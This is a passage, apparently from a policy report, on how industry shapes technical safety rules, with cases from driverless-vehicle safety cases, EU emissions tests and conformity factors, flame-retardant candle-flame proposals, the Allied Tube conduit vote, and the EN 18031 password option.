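The argument for regulating the process is that open roads are too varied for any fixed set of tests. A company can tune its software to pass the tests, and the car may still fail in a situation nobody thought to include. Driving more test miles does not solve the problem either. Americans suffer a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so a manufacturer would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to be 95 per cent confident that its system was no worse than that rate. It would have to start again after any major software change. An audited process and a structured argument can at least cover rare events that will not occur in any test programme.

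Critics object that the manufacturer chooses the claims, runs the tests and writes up the evidence. Consumer Reports warned that without independent evaluation, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". The risk is greatest in the United States, where no authority approves a vehicle before sale. Sidley thought the country would almost certainly not write the UN text into its own law.

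In Britain, the people who prepared a safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, did not take it seriously enough. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer had prepared the safety case for the defence ministry with an independent adviser. A public review in 2009 found that they had missed the danger, partly because everyone involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe.

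The Alliance objected that the draft did not specify whether the independent reviewer of a safety case must come from outside the company, what qualifications auditors need or how often they must audit. It raised these points partly to argue for internal reviewers and against any American review before sale. It also doubted that any country had the expertise to assess safety cases as deeply as the draft envisaged. If that is true, European authorities will struggle too, and may check whether a safety case is complete instead of whether it is right.

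Under mutual recognition, the quality of each authority matters to all the others. In January, Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements for authorities also applied to countries that receive approvals without granting them, and the UK's representative answered that they applied only to the authority that grants the approval. A manufacturer can therefore take its safety case to the authority it finds most receptive, and other countries would normally have to accept the approval.

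The Alliance's other criticism is harder to dismiss as self-interest. The Alliance argued that regulating a company's process does not set a minimum level of safety, because the outcome depends on the people who carry out the process. Regulation No. 157 set a minimum for a narrow task. The new regulation covers nearly every road, and for most of them the minimum depends on what an approval authority is prepared to defend.

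### Reactions and the next round of amendments

The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, welcomed the rules as a beginning but said they should not count as the "definitive validation of this technology". In FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), its advocacy director, Stefano Ammirati, called for close monitoring of real-world results. He also wanted regulators to ensure that responsibility does not pass to the user while the system is driving, and warned against underestimating how demanding it is for people to supervise such systems. ETSC and its government allies addressed the same weakness in their proposals on handovers.

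In a comment, the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) supported the focus on performance over prescription. The Consumer Technology Association, in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), asked that reporting duties be achievable and proportionate to risk.

Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with animals and AI, asked for the definition of "other road user" to include animals. GRVA's experts replied in May that the draft already listed animal behaviour in as much detail as pedestrian behaviour, and some asked whether a car would have to respond to insects. They deferred the question to a later session.

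The drafters expect to amend both regulations at least twice, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Under the proposed mandate, a successor group with six co-chairs would have to deliver interim proposals by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029. It plans to hold its first meeting in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026. Its likely topics include remote assistance by human operators and the monitoring of vehicles in use. The UK has listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions that have no matching requirement. Some of these mismatches may date from when separate groups worked on requirements and validation.

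Japan raised the issue most relevant to AI, which is how to regulate "end-to-end" systems, where one AI model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding how to drive. In an October 2026 paper, Japan described how hard it is to see how such a model reaches a decision, reproduce its behaviour and find the cause of an accident. These difficulties affect the safety case, which depends on someone being able to explain why the system will behave safely. Japan proposed that the group first identify the issues, then discuss whether such systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the text.

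A workshop under GRVA will discuss how authorities apply the rules. Canada, France and Japan chair it, and OICA shares the secretary's post with the TÜV Association, which represents German inspection and testing companies. Both secretaries represent businesses with a stake in how much assessment the rules require, but their interests probably differ, because carmakers pay testing companies for audits. The guidance on interpreting the regulation should reach a vote in March 2027, some weeks after Regulation No. 185 is due to take effect.

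The European Commission is looking for measurements that could give authorities more evidence. Its researchers tested warning signs on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. The Commission presented such indicators as support for safety cases and for monitoring vehicles in use. An authority could use them to notice that a fleet was driving too close to other cars before anyone was hurt, though they would not turn "competent and careful" into a number.

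## What happened when carmakers helped write the emissions tests?

Instruments can measure what a car emits on an ordinary road, which gives emissions tests an outside benchmark that the driverless-vehicle regulation still lacks. Carmakers helped write two tests that the EU now uses to approve cars. The Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP) measures carbon dioxide (CO₂), fuel use and pollutants in a laboratory. The real-driving-emissions test measures nitrogen oxides and particles on the road.

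### How laboratory results drift from the road

In a laboratory test, the car's wheels turn on rollers while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds and instruments collect the exhaust. The rollers have to imitate the resistance of air and tyres. Engineers work out how much resistance to set using a coast-down test, in which they bring the car up to speed on a track, put it in neutral and time how quickly it slows down.

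Each step leaves some room for choice. A car that coasts further, because its tyres are better or the track is warmer, is tested with less resistance on the rollers and burns less fuel in the laboratory. The engine also does less work if the battery starts fully charged, and it wastes less fuel if it starts warm. TUG and TNO (2014), a technical university in Graz and a Dutch research organisation, examined such effects in the WLTP to work out how results could be corrected. These included battery charge, the temperature at which the car stands before the test, gear shifts and inaccurate roller settings. Each effect is small, but a manufacturer can push them all in its own favour while staying within every tolerance.

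Software can widen the gap much further. The WLTP's predecessor, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), involved gentle driving at 20 to 30 °C. In April 2012 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's laboratory, was testing a diesel car that met its limit for nitrogen oxides only within that temperature range. An official in the Commission's industry department replied that this was "a clear case of 'hard' cycle beating", according to the European Parliament's *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017).

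Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had fitted its American diesels with software that cheated the official test. EU law bans such "defeat devices" but allows exceptions, such as to protect the engine from damage. The vast majority of carmakers selling in the EU told the inquiry that they used the exceptions.

### The CO₂ gap before and after the worldwide test

In *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (2026), Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff analysed records from about 8 million cars and found that petrol, diesel and ordinary hybrid cars registered in 2023 emitted 19 per cent more CO₂ on the road than their official WLTP values, up from 18 per cent for cars registered in 2021. They work for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation that favours stricter emission rules, but their data came from meters that the EU has required in new cars since 2021.

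The Commission's first analysis of the meters, which covered over 617,000 cars, found a gap of 23.7 per cent for petrol cars and 18.1 per cent for diesels, according to InsideEVs. The two analyses used different samples and methods, but both found a gap of roughly a fifth.

For the years before cars had on-board fuel meters, researchers rely on German drivers who log their fuel use on a website. In those logs, the gap between real-world and official fuel consumption under the old NEDC test grew from 4 per cent in 2001 to about 37 per cent in 2016. After the WLTP replaced the NEDC, the gap was about 8 per cent for cars built in 2018. It grew to 14.1 per cent in 2022, according to the ICCT (2024), but the 2026 report puts the user-reported gap at 11 to 12 per cent for 2021 to 2023.

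The worldwide test (WLTP) was therefore a clear improvement on the test it replaced. Its early results may make it look slightly better than it was, because carmakers had a reason to declare high WLTP values until 2020, when the EU used those values to set their later targets.

Some gap between test results and results on the road is unavoidable, since no single test can represent both a commuter in Stockholm and a family on a Spanish motorway in August. A growing gap is harder to excuse, because if the test stays the same and drivers do not change much, the most likely explanation is that manufacturers are learning to do well on the test.

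Plug-in hybrids are much worse. Those registered in 2023 emitted about five times their official value, against 3.65 times for those registered in 2021. The main cause is a formula for the share of driving done on electricity, known as the utility factor. The official value is roughly

utility factor × emissions with a charged battery + (1 − utility factor) × emissions with an empty one.

As an invented example, suppose a car emits nothing on a charged battery and 160 grams per kilometre on an empty one. If the formula assumes 85 per cent electric driving, the official value is 24 grams, but the car emits 104 grams when its owner drives on electricity only 35 per cent of the time.

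The EU is correcting the formula in steps by lengthening its reference distance, which lowers the assumed electric share. The distance rises from 800 to 2,200 and then 4,260 kilometres, with the last step beginning in 2027, according to the ICCT's *Euro 6e* (2022). newmobility.news (2026) reported that a draft in the European Parliament would suspend later corrections.

These gaps matter because EU law sets carmakers' CO₂ targets in official values. Between 2018 and 2023 the official average for new cars fell by 28 per cent, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that real emissions fell by 15 per cent. For cars with engines, the official average fell by 16 per cent and estimated real emissions by 1 per cent, so nearly all the reported improvement in these cars occurred only in laboratory tests.

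### Who drafted the worldwide test

Governments led the WLTP group, and the carmakers' association OICA also held posts in it. The work began in November 2007, according to *Entwicklung einer neuen, harmonisierten Testprozedur im Rahmen der Fahrzyklusentwicklung (WLTP)* (2019), published by Germany's environment agency. One subgroup developed the driving cycle from about 765,000 kilometres of recorded driving, and another developed the test procedure.

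Within the procedure subgroup, a smaller group handled cars with combustion engines. Its chairs came from the German transport ministry and UTAC, a French testing organisation, and its co-chair came from OICA, according to the WLTP DTP Lab Process ICE subgroup's *Lab Process ICE Subgroup Terms of Reference & Plan of Activity* (2010). The co-chair kept the list of open issues, so an industry representative recorded what remained in dispute.

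The members were to compare American, Japanese and UN rules, choose the best content or write their own, and draft the text. Their principles included narrow tolerances, physically reasonable results and cost-effectiveness. Narrow tolerances protect the public because they leave less room to choose favourable test conditions, but they also suit manufacturers who want consistent results across laboratories.

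According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Status report of the WLTP Informal Group* (2014), the group's chair and drafting coordinator in January 2014 came from the EU, its vice-chair came from Japan, and one of its two technical secretaries came from OICA. Two months earlier, an OICA expert had presented the subgroups' technical reports to the parent working party.

Campaigners also had some part in the drafting. GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR No. 15*, a list of the papers on the worldwide test, includes a 2013 proposal on the assumed load of vans that the Commission, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands signed with Transport & Environment (T&E), a European campaign group. In 2014 the informal group received comments on its draft from Japan, T&E and OICA members. Carmakers sometimes wrote under their own names. The 2015 papers on GlobalAutoRegs include contributions from Audi, BMW and Ford, and from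 Daimler jointly with the Dutch approval authority.

This is weak evidence of regulatory capture. The benchmark shows that the WLTP still understates emissions, in manufacturers' favour, but nothing in these papers links the remaining gap to a particular industry proposal. The same group, which included the same carmakers, also replaced a test that had become far more misleading.

The delay is stronger evidence against the group. The combustion-engine subgroup planned to finish its draft by the autumn of 2011, but WP.29 did not adopt the regulation until March 2014, and the EU first required the test for new models in September 2017. Meanwhile, the gap under the old test kept growing. The subject was complicated, but carmakers benefited from each year of delay, whether or not they caused it.

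### The real-driving-emissions working group

The gap between test and road emissions was more dangerous for diesel cars' nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. The EU's Euro standards lowered the limit for diesel cars from 500 to 80 milligrams per kilometre, according to the Joint Research Centre, but emissions on the road had hardly changed in the 15 years before the Parliament's inquiry. In road tests the centre published in 2011, diesels emitted on average two to four times the legal limit. The European Environment Agency estimated that nitrogen dioxide levels above EU air-quality standards contributed to about 72,000 premature deaths in 2012, though diesel cars were only one source.

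The remedy was a portable emissions measurement system, a set of instruments that a car carries while driving in traffic. The Joint Research Centre concluded in November 2010 that such systems were accurate enough for regulation. In January 2011 the Commission set up a working group to write the test, more than four years before the Volkswagen scandal.

The Commission ran this group and set its agenda, and the group was not part of WP.29. Companies filled most of the seats. The Parliament's inquiry examined three meetings held between May and September 2016, each attended by 43 to 47 people.

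| Affiliation | Participants per meeting |
|---|---|
| Carmakers | 21–23 |
| Other automotive companies | 9–12 |
| Member states | 5–7 |
| Technical services (testing organisations) | 1–5 |
| Research institutes and civil society | 1–2 |

Industry representatives thus made up about seven in ten attendees. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Corporate capture at the root of the problem* (2017) separately counted 41 members, of whom 32 came from companies or their lobby firms and six from non-governmental organisations. The campaigners probably counted registered members and the inquiry counted attendees, which would explain why the campaigners found six such organisations and the inquiry at most two. The Commission had not rejected any applications to join, but groups without money could not send someone to every meeting.

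The meetings the inquiry examined took place after the most disputed decision, on the emission limits, so they show the group's usual make-up but not who was present for that decision. Other evidence from the earlier years shows that the group chose a test method in February 2013, a year later than planned, and completed the first package of rules in November 2014, 14 months after it had planned to finish drafting.

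The Parliament blamed industry for part of the delay. Its inquiry concluded that industry representatives "constantly delayed its work by re-opening topics" that others considered settled, and that officials had worried about carmakers' resistance to the portable instruments. But officials from the Commission and the Joint Research Centre denied political interference, and other witnesses pointed out that early instruments were inaccurate and that EU decisions take time.

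The inquiry was a political exercise, and the Commission kept such poor minutes that the Parliament called it maladministration. Even so, the inquiry's account of the delay comes closer than anything in the WLTP papers to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture, because it identifies an action by the industry, a plausible motive and a harm to the public.

Only a few member states, such as the UK, the Netherlands, Germany, France, Denmark and Spain, took part in the group, which left it largely to the carmakers. The inquiry attributed industry's influence partly to the Commission's lack of technical staff.

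### The conformity factor

A car tested in traffic may exceed the limit because the instruments are slightly wrong, so regulators allow a margin called the conformity factor. DieselNet's *EU*, a guide to the rules, gives the formula:

permitted emissions on the road = conformity factor × legal limit.

The EU agreed on a factor of 2.1 for new models from September 2017 and for all new cars two years later. A factor of 1.5 was to follow for new models in 2020 and all new cars in 2021. With a limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre, a factor of 2.1 permits 168 milligrams and a factor of 1.5 permits 120.

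Instrument error justified only part of this. According to the inquiry, measuring on the road added at most about 30 per cent uncertainty, and 18.75 per cent on average. Thirty per cent of the 80-milligram limit is 24 milligrams, so instrument error can explain 24 of the 88 extra milligrams that the first factor allowed. The other 64 were a concession to cars that manufacturers had not designed to meet the limit on the road. At the second stage, instrument error can explain 24 of the 40 extra milligrams.

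National governments, not the working group, agreed these numbers on 28 October 2015 in the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles. In this type of committee, known as a comitology committee, officials from the member states vote on detailed rules that the Commission proposes under an existing law. The Commission's first draft had proposed a factor towards the lower end of 1.6 to 2.2, followed by one towards the lower end of 1.2 to 1.6. Eleven governments strongly opposed the draft and settled for higher figures: Italy, Spain, France, Slovakia, Romania, Hungary, the Czech Republic, Bulgaria, Poland, the UK and Austria. Some of them took a different position in public.

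Carmakers still had a part in the result. Their European association, ACEA, supported the two-step compromise, and several of the eleven countries have large car factories whose owners did not need to persuade the working group if they could persuade a ministry. The inquiry found that the factors reflected demands for leniency from both member states and manufacturers. But officials cast the votes, and they had a stricter draft in front of them.

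The Commission could have taken the dispute to ministers in the Council but did not. The Parliament could have vetoed the rule, and its environment committee voted to do so in December 2015, according to the Greens/EFA press release *EU car pollution rules* (2015). The full Parliament narrowly let the rule through, though its own inquiry later condemned it.

The inquiry's conclusions are also harsher than some of its evidence. It concluded that conformity factors were technically unjustifiable, but several of the experts it heard thought a legal test needed some margin. Most of these experts objected to the size of the first factor, because many cars already on sale could have met the limit with a factor of about 1.5.

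### Paris, Brussels and Madrid go to court

The three cities asked the EU's General Court to annul the new limits. They argued that the Commission had no right to set limits weaker than the Euro 6 standard, and that these limits would prevent them from restricting polluting cars that had passed the test.

In December 2018, Paris, Brussels and Madrid won their challenge to the European Commission's looser nitrogen oxide limits for road tests. The General Court of the European Union held that the Euro 6 limit was an essential element of a law adopted by the Parliament and the Council, so the Commission could not change it through an implementing rule. Even if technical constraints justified some adjustment, the gap between the two limits was so large that nobody could tell whether a car complied with Euro 6, according to the court's *Press Release No 198/18* (2018). The court annulled only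 the Commission's limits and kept them in force for a transitional period. It rejected Paris's claim for one euro in damages for harm to its image.

Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed. Meanwhile the Commission proposed to reinstate the factors through ordinary legislation, and a committee of the European Parliament agreed that they should never have gone through comitology. Courthouse News reported that in 2021 an advocate general, who advises the higher court, also sided with the cities.

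The Court of Justice ended the case on 13 January 2022 by setting aside the judgment and dismissing the cities' actions as inadmissible. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 2/22* (2022), the court held that the rule did not directly concern the cities because EU approval law governs the sale and registration of cars. It does not stop a city from restricting local traffic to protect the environment, which was the power the cities had feared losing. The court did not rule on whether the Commission could lawfully raise the limits.

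The case also shows how hard it is for outsiders to challenge a technical rule. Three capital cities with polluted streets litigated for almost six years without getting a final ruling on the substance of their challenge.

### What the road test did for newer diesels

Even the weak version of the test changed what manufacturers had to build. The Joint Research Centre's range of two to four times the limit would mean 360 to 720 milligrams on the road under the older Euro 5 limit of 180 milligrams. A car that must stay below 168 milligrams in traffic can emit less than half of the lower figure.

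Diesels approved under the test have since emitted far less in road measurements than earlier generations, and many of the newer cars stay below 80 milligrams. The equipment that cleans the exhaust already existed, and manufacturers had to fit enough of it and keep it working outside the laboratory. Every expert and witness who discussed road testing with the inquiry, including the carmakers, considered it a definite improvement.

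The margin has also shrunk. The 2015 rule required an annual review, and the European Commission (2017) told the Parliament that work on it had begun that May. The factor for the second stage fell from 1.5 to 1.43, and the Euro 6e rules cut it to 1.10 for new models from September 2023 and for all new cars a year later. That permits 88 milligrams, close to the legal limit. According to EUR-Lex, the Commission based the latest cut on two reviews of the instruments by the Joint Research Centre. The Centre is a public laboratory that could supply the evidence without asking the carmakers, and the required annual review gave officials a reason to use it.

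The improvement has limits. The test covers a defined range of temperatures, altitudes and driving styles, and a car may emit more outside that range. Diesels sold before 2017 will also stay on the road for years.

The Joint Research Centre has since helped bring the EU test to the UN forum. It reports that it analysed 79 road trips by 11 cars to prepare for a UN group on real-driving emissions.

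In the 2023 negotiations over Euro 7, the EU's next standard, the Commission wanted stricter test conditions for cars and vans. As in 2015, the resistance on record came from national governments. Several objected that the investment would cost too much for the environmental benefit, and the compromise text went back to the Euro 6e tests, according to the Council of the European Union.

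## What does the record of electrical and electronic safety standards show?

Company engineers write most of the text of electrical safety standards, and national standards bodies or the members of a private association vote on it. Governments take little part, whereas they led the WP.29 group that wrote the worldwide emissions test. The electrical process is therefore more industry-led, because companies can influence the vote as well as the text.

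### One standard for televisions and computers

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the global standards body for electrical goods, long had separate safety standards for home entertainment (IEC 60065) and computers (IEC 60950). *Overview & Gap Analysis of Hazard Based Safety Engineering (HBSE)* (Bullmer, 2019) traces the first to 1952, when it covered radio receivers, and the second to 1986. By the 2000s televisions contained computers and computers played films, so the division made little sense.

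The IEC committee for this equipment, TC 108, decided to write a new standard instead of merging the two. It built on ECMA-287, which the European Computer Manufacturers Association had developed in the late 1990s, according to the trade magazine Power Systems Design. The new standard, IEC 62368-1, came out in 2010, according to *62368-1 Safety Standard Transition is a Critical Update*, a guide from the components distributor Mouser. The European version, CENELEC's *Audio/video, information and communication technology equipment* (2020), supersedes both older series. Both lapsed there on 20 December 2020, according to a manufacturer's notice that the blogger Engdahl reproduces.

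The older standards set requirements by type of product, while IEC 62368-1 sets them by source of energy, such as electricity, heat or moving parts. Ecma International's *ECMA TR 106* (2013), the computer makers' own comparison of the standards, lists this among the main differences. Engineers sort each source into one of three classes by how noticeable its energy is and how badly it could hurt someone, as the software company Altium explains. A person may feel class 1 energy but it does not hurt, class 2 can hurt, and class 3 can injure. The designer then puts safeguards between the source and the person, an approach the trade magazine Electronic Design describes as a "three-block model" of source, safeguard and body.

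In a phone charger, the 230 volts from the wall socket can kill and count as class 3, while the 5 volts that reach the phone are harmless and count as class 1. The owner will touch the 5-volt side, so the designer has to keep the mains voltage away from it with two safeguards, such as two separate layers of insulation, so that one still protects the owner if the other fails. A single reinforced layer is also acceptable if it is as good as both. Class 2 energy needs only one safeguard, and class 1 needs none. A laboratory then tests the insulation with a voltage far above that of the mains.

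The same reasoning applies to a device that did not exist when the committee wrote the standard. The standard also keeps numerical limits between the classes, so two laboratories should classify the same charger the same way. The driverless-vehicle regulation, by contrast, lets the manufacturer choose the comparison driver.

Mouser's guide lists it as an advantage that engineers now look for hazards in advance instead of reacting to incidents. No study appears to have compared fires or injuries from equipment built to the old and new standards, so it is unclear whether this prevents more accidents. Such a study would be difficult because homes contain both kinds of equipment and the products have also changed. The electrical limits draw on medical research into how current affects the body, which supports the limits but does not show whether the new standards prevent more accidents.

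Some of the best testimony for IEC 62368 comes from campaigners who fought TC 108 over another part of the same draft. GoodElectronics' *Scientists researchers NGOs DCA lead electronics industry to environmental victory* accepts that most of IEC 62368 improves on the existing standards. The change also cost manufacturers money, because some products already on sale needed a new investigation to keep their certification. On the evidence so far, IEC 62368-1 has succeeded in its engineering method and its adoption, even though its starting text came from the industry it regulates.

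### The candle-flame proposals

The campaigners objected to Clause 7 of the draft, which covered fires that start outside the product. The clause would have required most household electronics to withstand a candle flame for three minutes, according to Hoff (2008), writing for Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group among the campaigners.

Laboratories rate plastics by how they burn. Most casings were rated HB, which means a flame takes more than three minutes to travel four inches along a horizontal strip. A later version of the proposal required casings with more than 300 grams of plastic to be rated at least V-1, which means the plastic stops burning by itself after contact with a vertical flame. According to *The Case Against Candle Resistant Electronics* (Blum and Balan, 2015), manufacturers would most likely have reached V-1 by adding flame retardants, the cheapest of which contain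 bromine or chlorine.

That gave the chemical industry a large stake in a stricter rule. Blum and Balan reproduce a 2008 estimate that the flame retardants for a $300 television would cost between $11.21 and $23.03, depending on the chemical. The requirement would have brought suppliers $11 million to $23 million for every million televisions.

The proposal came from an American group, the National Association of State Fire Marshals (NASFM), which began campaigning in 2000 and took the idea to the IEC in 2002. A formal proposal for new work followed in April 2005, according to *Accidentally Caused Candle Flame Ignition*, the project record of the German standards body DIN. NASFM shared a Washington address and some employees with Sparber & Associates, a firm that lobbied for flame-retardant makers, according to a 2009 article in the trade magazine Conformity. Lobbying reports from 1999 show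 that an industry forum had paid the firm. The forum's funders included the American manufacturers Albemarle and Great Lakes Chemical. Chemical industry representatives later joined TC 108's national committees around the world and worked with the fire marshals there.

Most of this account comes from the winning side. Arlene Blum, a chemist who led the campaign against the clause, co-wrote both the *Conformity* article and the 2015 paper. But the evidence on fires came largely from people with nothing to gain. At a forum in March 2000, John Hall, who directed fire statistics at the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), concluded that computer equipment being ignited from outside was not a safety priority. Bill King, an engineer at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, had reviewed 75 fire records and found no fires of the kind the fire marshals described. A 2007 NFPA report found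 that 3 per cent of candle fires in the United States involved appliances, and that these fires caused no deaths and about $5 million a year in property damage.

The hazard was real, since the fire marshals' tests showed that a burning casing could set a whole room alight. The dispute was over how often this happens. Supporters relied heavily on television fires in one Stockholm suburb in the 1990s, which Blum and Balan call a statistical outlier.

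Electronics makers opposed the rule at first, and their American trade associations argued that the risk was too low to justify it. But NASFM had filmed particular companies' products burning and reportedly threatened to use the films in advertisements, according to *Conformity*. The manufacturers gave way and voted to develop the requirement. In December 2007 Blum asked a voting member of TC 108 about the health effects. The member told her that thirty countries were already voting and "you can see it in April after it passes".

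Opponents of the clause had a few months to respond. Michael Kirschner, a consultant to electronics companies, joined the American committee through his firm's membership of the national standards body, ANSI. Blum assembled a 46-page paper on fire data, toxicity and recycling. Scientists, doctors, firefighters and campaign groups then petitioned their national committees in 30 countries. Norway's committee had been inclined to accept the clause because it was supposed to reduce fires. Its director, Tore Trondvold, told Bellona that input from environmental groups was crucial in changing the committee's position.

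Eighteen of the 34 member countries voted against taking the draft forward, according to Hoff. Under IEC rules, a draft fails at this stage if more than a quarter of the votes are negative, so nine opponents would have been enough if all 34 countries voted. This threshold makes a draft much easier to block than to pass. It protected the public here, but companies can use it just as easily to block a safety rule they dislike.

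The proposal kept coming back in other forms. In July 2008 TC 108's secretary suggested moving the requirement to an annex for information only, according to DIN's *Secretary proposal to introduce into IEC 62368 an informative Annex Y*. Other national committees defeated the clause in drafts of the two older standards, and American and Canadian versions also failed. A European vote on televisions failed in March 2013, with Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the UK among the eleven countries against. The Green Science Policy Institute, which Blum directs, counted this as the sixth such defeat since 2008 in *Another unneeded "candle" standard defeated* (2013). Another vote was open until 18 March 2015, and that November ECOS announced in *Success! Harmful flame retardants a no-go* (2015) that the requirement would stay out of the international and European standards. The EU's grant to ECOS seems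 to have given it some influence here.

The candle test did pass as a voluntary document. The IEC issued it in 2006 as a technical specification, which binds nobody unless another standard refers to it, and European standards bodies approved their version on 27 April 2007, according to CENELEC's *CLC/TS 62441:2007* (2007). The IEC revised it in 2011 and describes its purpose as reducing the risk that a burning casing sets the whole room on fire. Countries that would not make the test compulsory were apparently willing to accept it as voluntary.

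The chemical makers were not the regulated industry, so the case does not fit the usual definition of capture. They wanted to sell something that the rule would have forced others to buy. Every change they sought made the text stricter, so looking only for weakened requirements would have missed the problem. The problem is clear from the fire statistics, which show that the benefit was small. The electronics industry estimated the extra flame retardant at up to 1.7 billion pounds a year, and many of the likely chemicals had harmed laboratory animals or lacked adequate health data.

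TC 108 was poorly equipped to weigh those health risks. The IEC requires an assessment of environmental impact, but the committee's members were specialists in electrical and fire safety, and few such specialists also know toxicology. Even excellent engineers could therefore have approved a harmful rule. A coalition that included companies with a financial interest in opposing the rule kept the committee from doing so. Without the electronics makers' doubts, the campaigners would probably have had a much harder fight.

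### Steel against plastic in the electrical code

The American dispute over conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls and floors, was cruder. In 1980 almost all conduit was steel, and a company called Indian Head began to offer a polyvinyl chloride (plastic) version that was cheaper to install. To sell it widely, the company needed approval in the National Electrical Code, which the NFPA, a private association, revises every three years. Many state and local governments turn the code into law with little or no change, and laboratories, insurers and inspectors also rely on it.

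An expert panel at the National Fire Protection Association approved plastic conduit for the 1981 edition of the National Electrical Code, but a simple majority at the association's annual meeting could still reject it. Allied Tube & Conduit, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, met with other steel companies and its sales agents, and they agreed to fill the meeting with new members who would vote against plastic conduit. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) describes what followed.

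The steel companies recruited 230 people, 155 of them through Allied alone, including the wife of a sales director, and paid more than $100,000 for their membership, registration and travel. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits where to sit and when to vote. Few recruits had the documents they needed to follow the discussion, and none spoke. Members rejected plastic conduit by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted as instructed, the other members favoured plastic conduit by 390 to 164.

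Indian Head appealed to the NFPA's board, which found that the steel companies had circumvented the rules without breaking them. Allied's lawyer likewise argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that the association allowed members to choose representatives and tell them how to vote.

Indian Head had sued under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. Allied admitted that it had conspired to keep plastic conduit out of the code and had a financial interest in doing so. The jury found that Allied had acted partly from a sincere belief that the product was unsafe. That belief had some basis, since scientists feared that burning polyvinyl chloride might release toxic fumes in high-rise buildings. The jury still held Allied liable and set damages at $3.8 million, which the law triples to $11.4 million.

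Allied's remaining defence was the Noerr doctrine, named after a 1961 case, which protects people who jointly lobby the government even if they mean to hurt a competitor. Allied argued that lobbying the NFPA was the most effective way to lobby governments, because so many of them adopt its code. The trial judge agreed and overturned the verdict, but an appeals court restored it.

In June 1988 the Supreme Court upheld the appeals court by seven votes to two. It held that a company with an economic interest has no Noerr immunity when it helps decide a product standard for a private association made up of market participants. Governments had given the NFPA no official authority, so the Court refused to treat it as a kind of legislature. Obeying the association's rules was no defence if those rules did not prevent biased decisions. Allied could have argued its scientific case to the NFPA or lobbied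 governments directly, but it risked liability by stacking the body with voters who shared its financial interest. Justices White and O'Connor dissented, arguing that everyone who takes part in writing such codes would now face antitrust suits.

The holding is narrow. The damages compensated Indian Head only for the code's own effect on the market, such as buyers avoiding an unapproved product, and not for harm that followed when governments enacted the code. The Court decided the case on that basis. In 1994 a federal appeals court refused damages in a fire code dispute because the harm had come through the acts of local officials. The protection is therefore weakest for a private text that matters mainly because a government makes it binding, which is the usual purpose of delegating a safety rule. The boundaries remain contested. The American Antitrust Institute (2025) cited *Allied Tube*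 in a brief arguing that the immunity should not cover fraudulent statements to official bodies.

The courts were also slow. The code approved plastic conduit for buildings of fewer than three storeys in 1984 and for all buildings in 1987, a year before the final judgment. The 1984 compromise addressed the fear of fires in tall buildings, and the expert panel might have reached it in 1980 if the meeting had debated fumes. The procedure let outsiders buy the vote, a flaw the expert panel could do nothing about.

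### The password option in EN 18031

The European Commission can attach restrictions to a finished harmonised standard when it cites the standard in the Official Journal, a check that neither the IEC nor the NFPA has.

In 2022 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for cybersecurity standards for radio equipment, which includes almost anything with a wireless connection. The joint committee JTC 13 wrote them, according to CEN's *EN 18031-2:2024* (2024). The first part covers internet-connected equipment in general; the second covers equipment that processes personal data, along with toys, childcare devices and wearables; and the third covers equipment that handles money. The standards body published the first part on 14 August 2024, according to CEN's *EN 18031-1:2024* (2024).

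The Commission cited all three on 28 January 2025, but with four restrictions. Its *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138* (2025) explains each one. The last column of the table follows the Commission's later guidance.

| Restriction | Parts | Commission's reason | Can the maker assess its own product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rationale" and "guidance" sections give no presumption | 1, 2, 3 | They contain no specifications | Yes |
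| No presumption if the user may go without a password | 1, 2, 3 | The risk of unauthorised access remains | Yes, if the product does not allow this |
| No presumption if a toy or childcare device lacks parental control | 2 | Some of the permitted access controls may not be compatible with it | Yes, if the product has parental control |
| No presumption from the criteria for secure updates | 3 | None of the listed methods is enough alone to protect financial assets | No |

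The password clauses covered default passwords, a common way into cheap cameras and routers, but a small option could defeat the requirement. Manufacturers could let users choose not to set or use any password. A company could have sold a baby monitor that strangers could access, complied fully with the standard and benefited from the presumption that its product was secure.

The option benefits manufacturers by sparing them complaints and support calls. The committee may also have had an innocent reason to include it, since a wireless speaker needs less protection than a baby monitor and a committee writing for both will look for flexibility. Outsiders cannot tell why it was included, because the confidentiality rules for JTC 21's drafts also apply to JTC 13's. The Commission did not need to know the reason to find that the clause fell short of the legal requirement.

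Manufacturers can still offer the option, but the restriction makes it more expensive. As with toys, a company that departs from the cited text, in this case by letting users skip the password, must pay an independent body to examine the product, according to the European Commission's *Guidance on the Application of the Harmonised Standards Series EN 18031:2024*. When the Commission wrote the guidance, 24 bodies were qualified to do this under the cybersecurity rules.

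Besides the notices on EN 18031, the Commission's list of standards for radio equipment, in the version of 11 December 2025 on EUR-Lex (2025), contains dozens of similar ones. Several close gaps that favor manufacturers. One standard for swallowable medical cameras let the manufacturer and the test laboratory agree on a different model of the human torso, but the presumption of conformity does not apply if they do. Standards for broadcast receivers give no presumption on certain unwanted emissions if the company treats the tests as optional or skips them. Other notices correct mistakes, such as a frequency of 29,090 MHz that should be 27,090 MHz.

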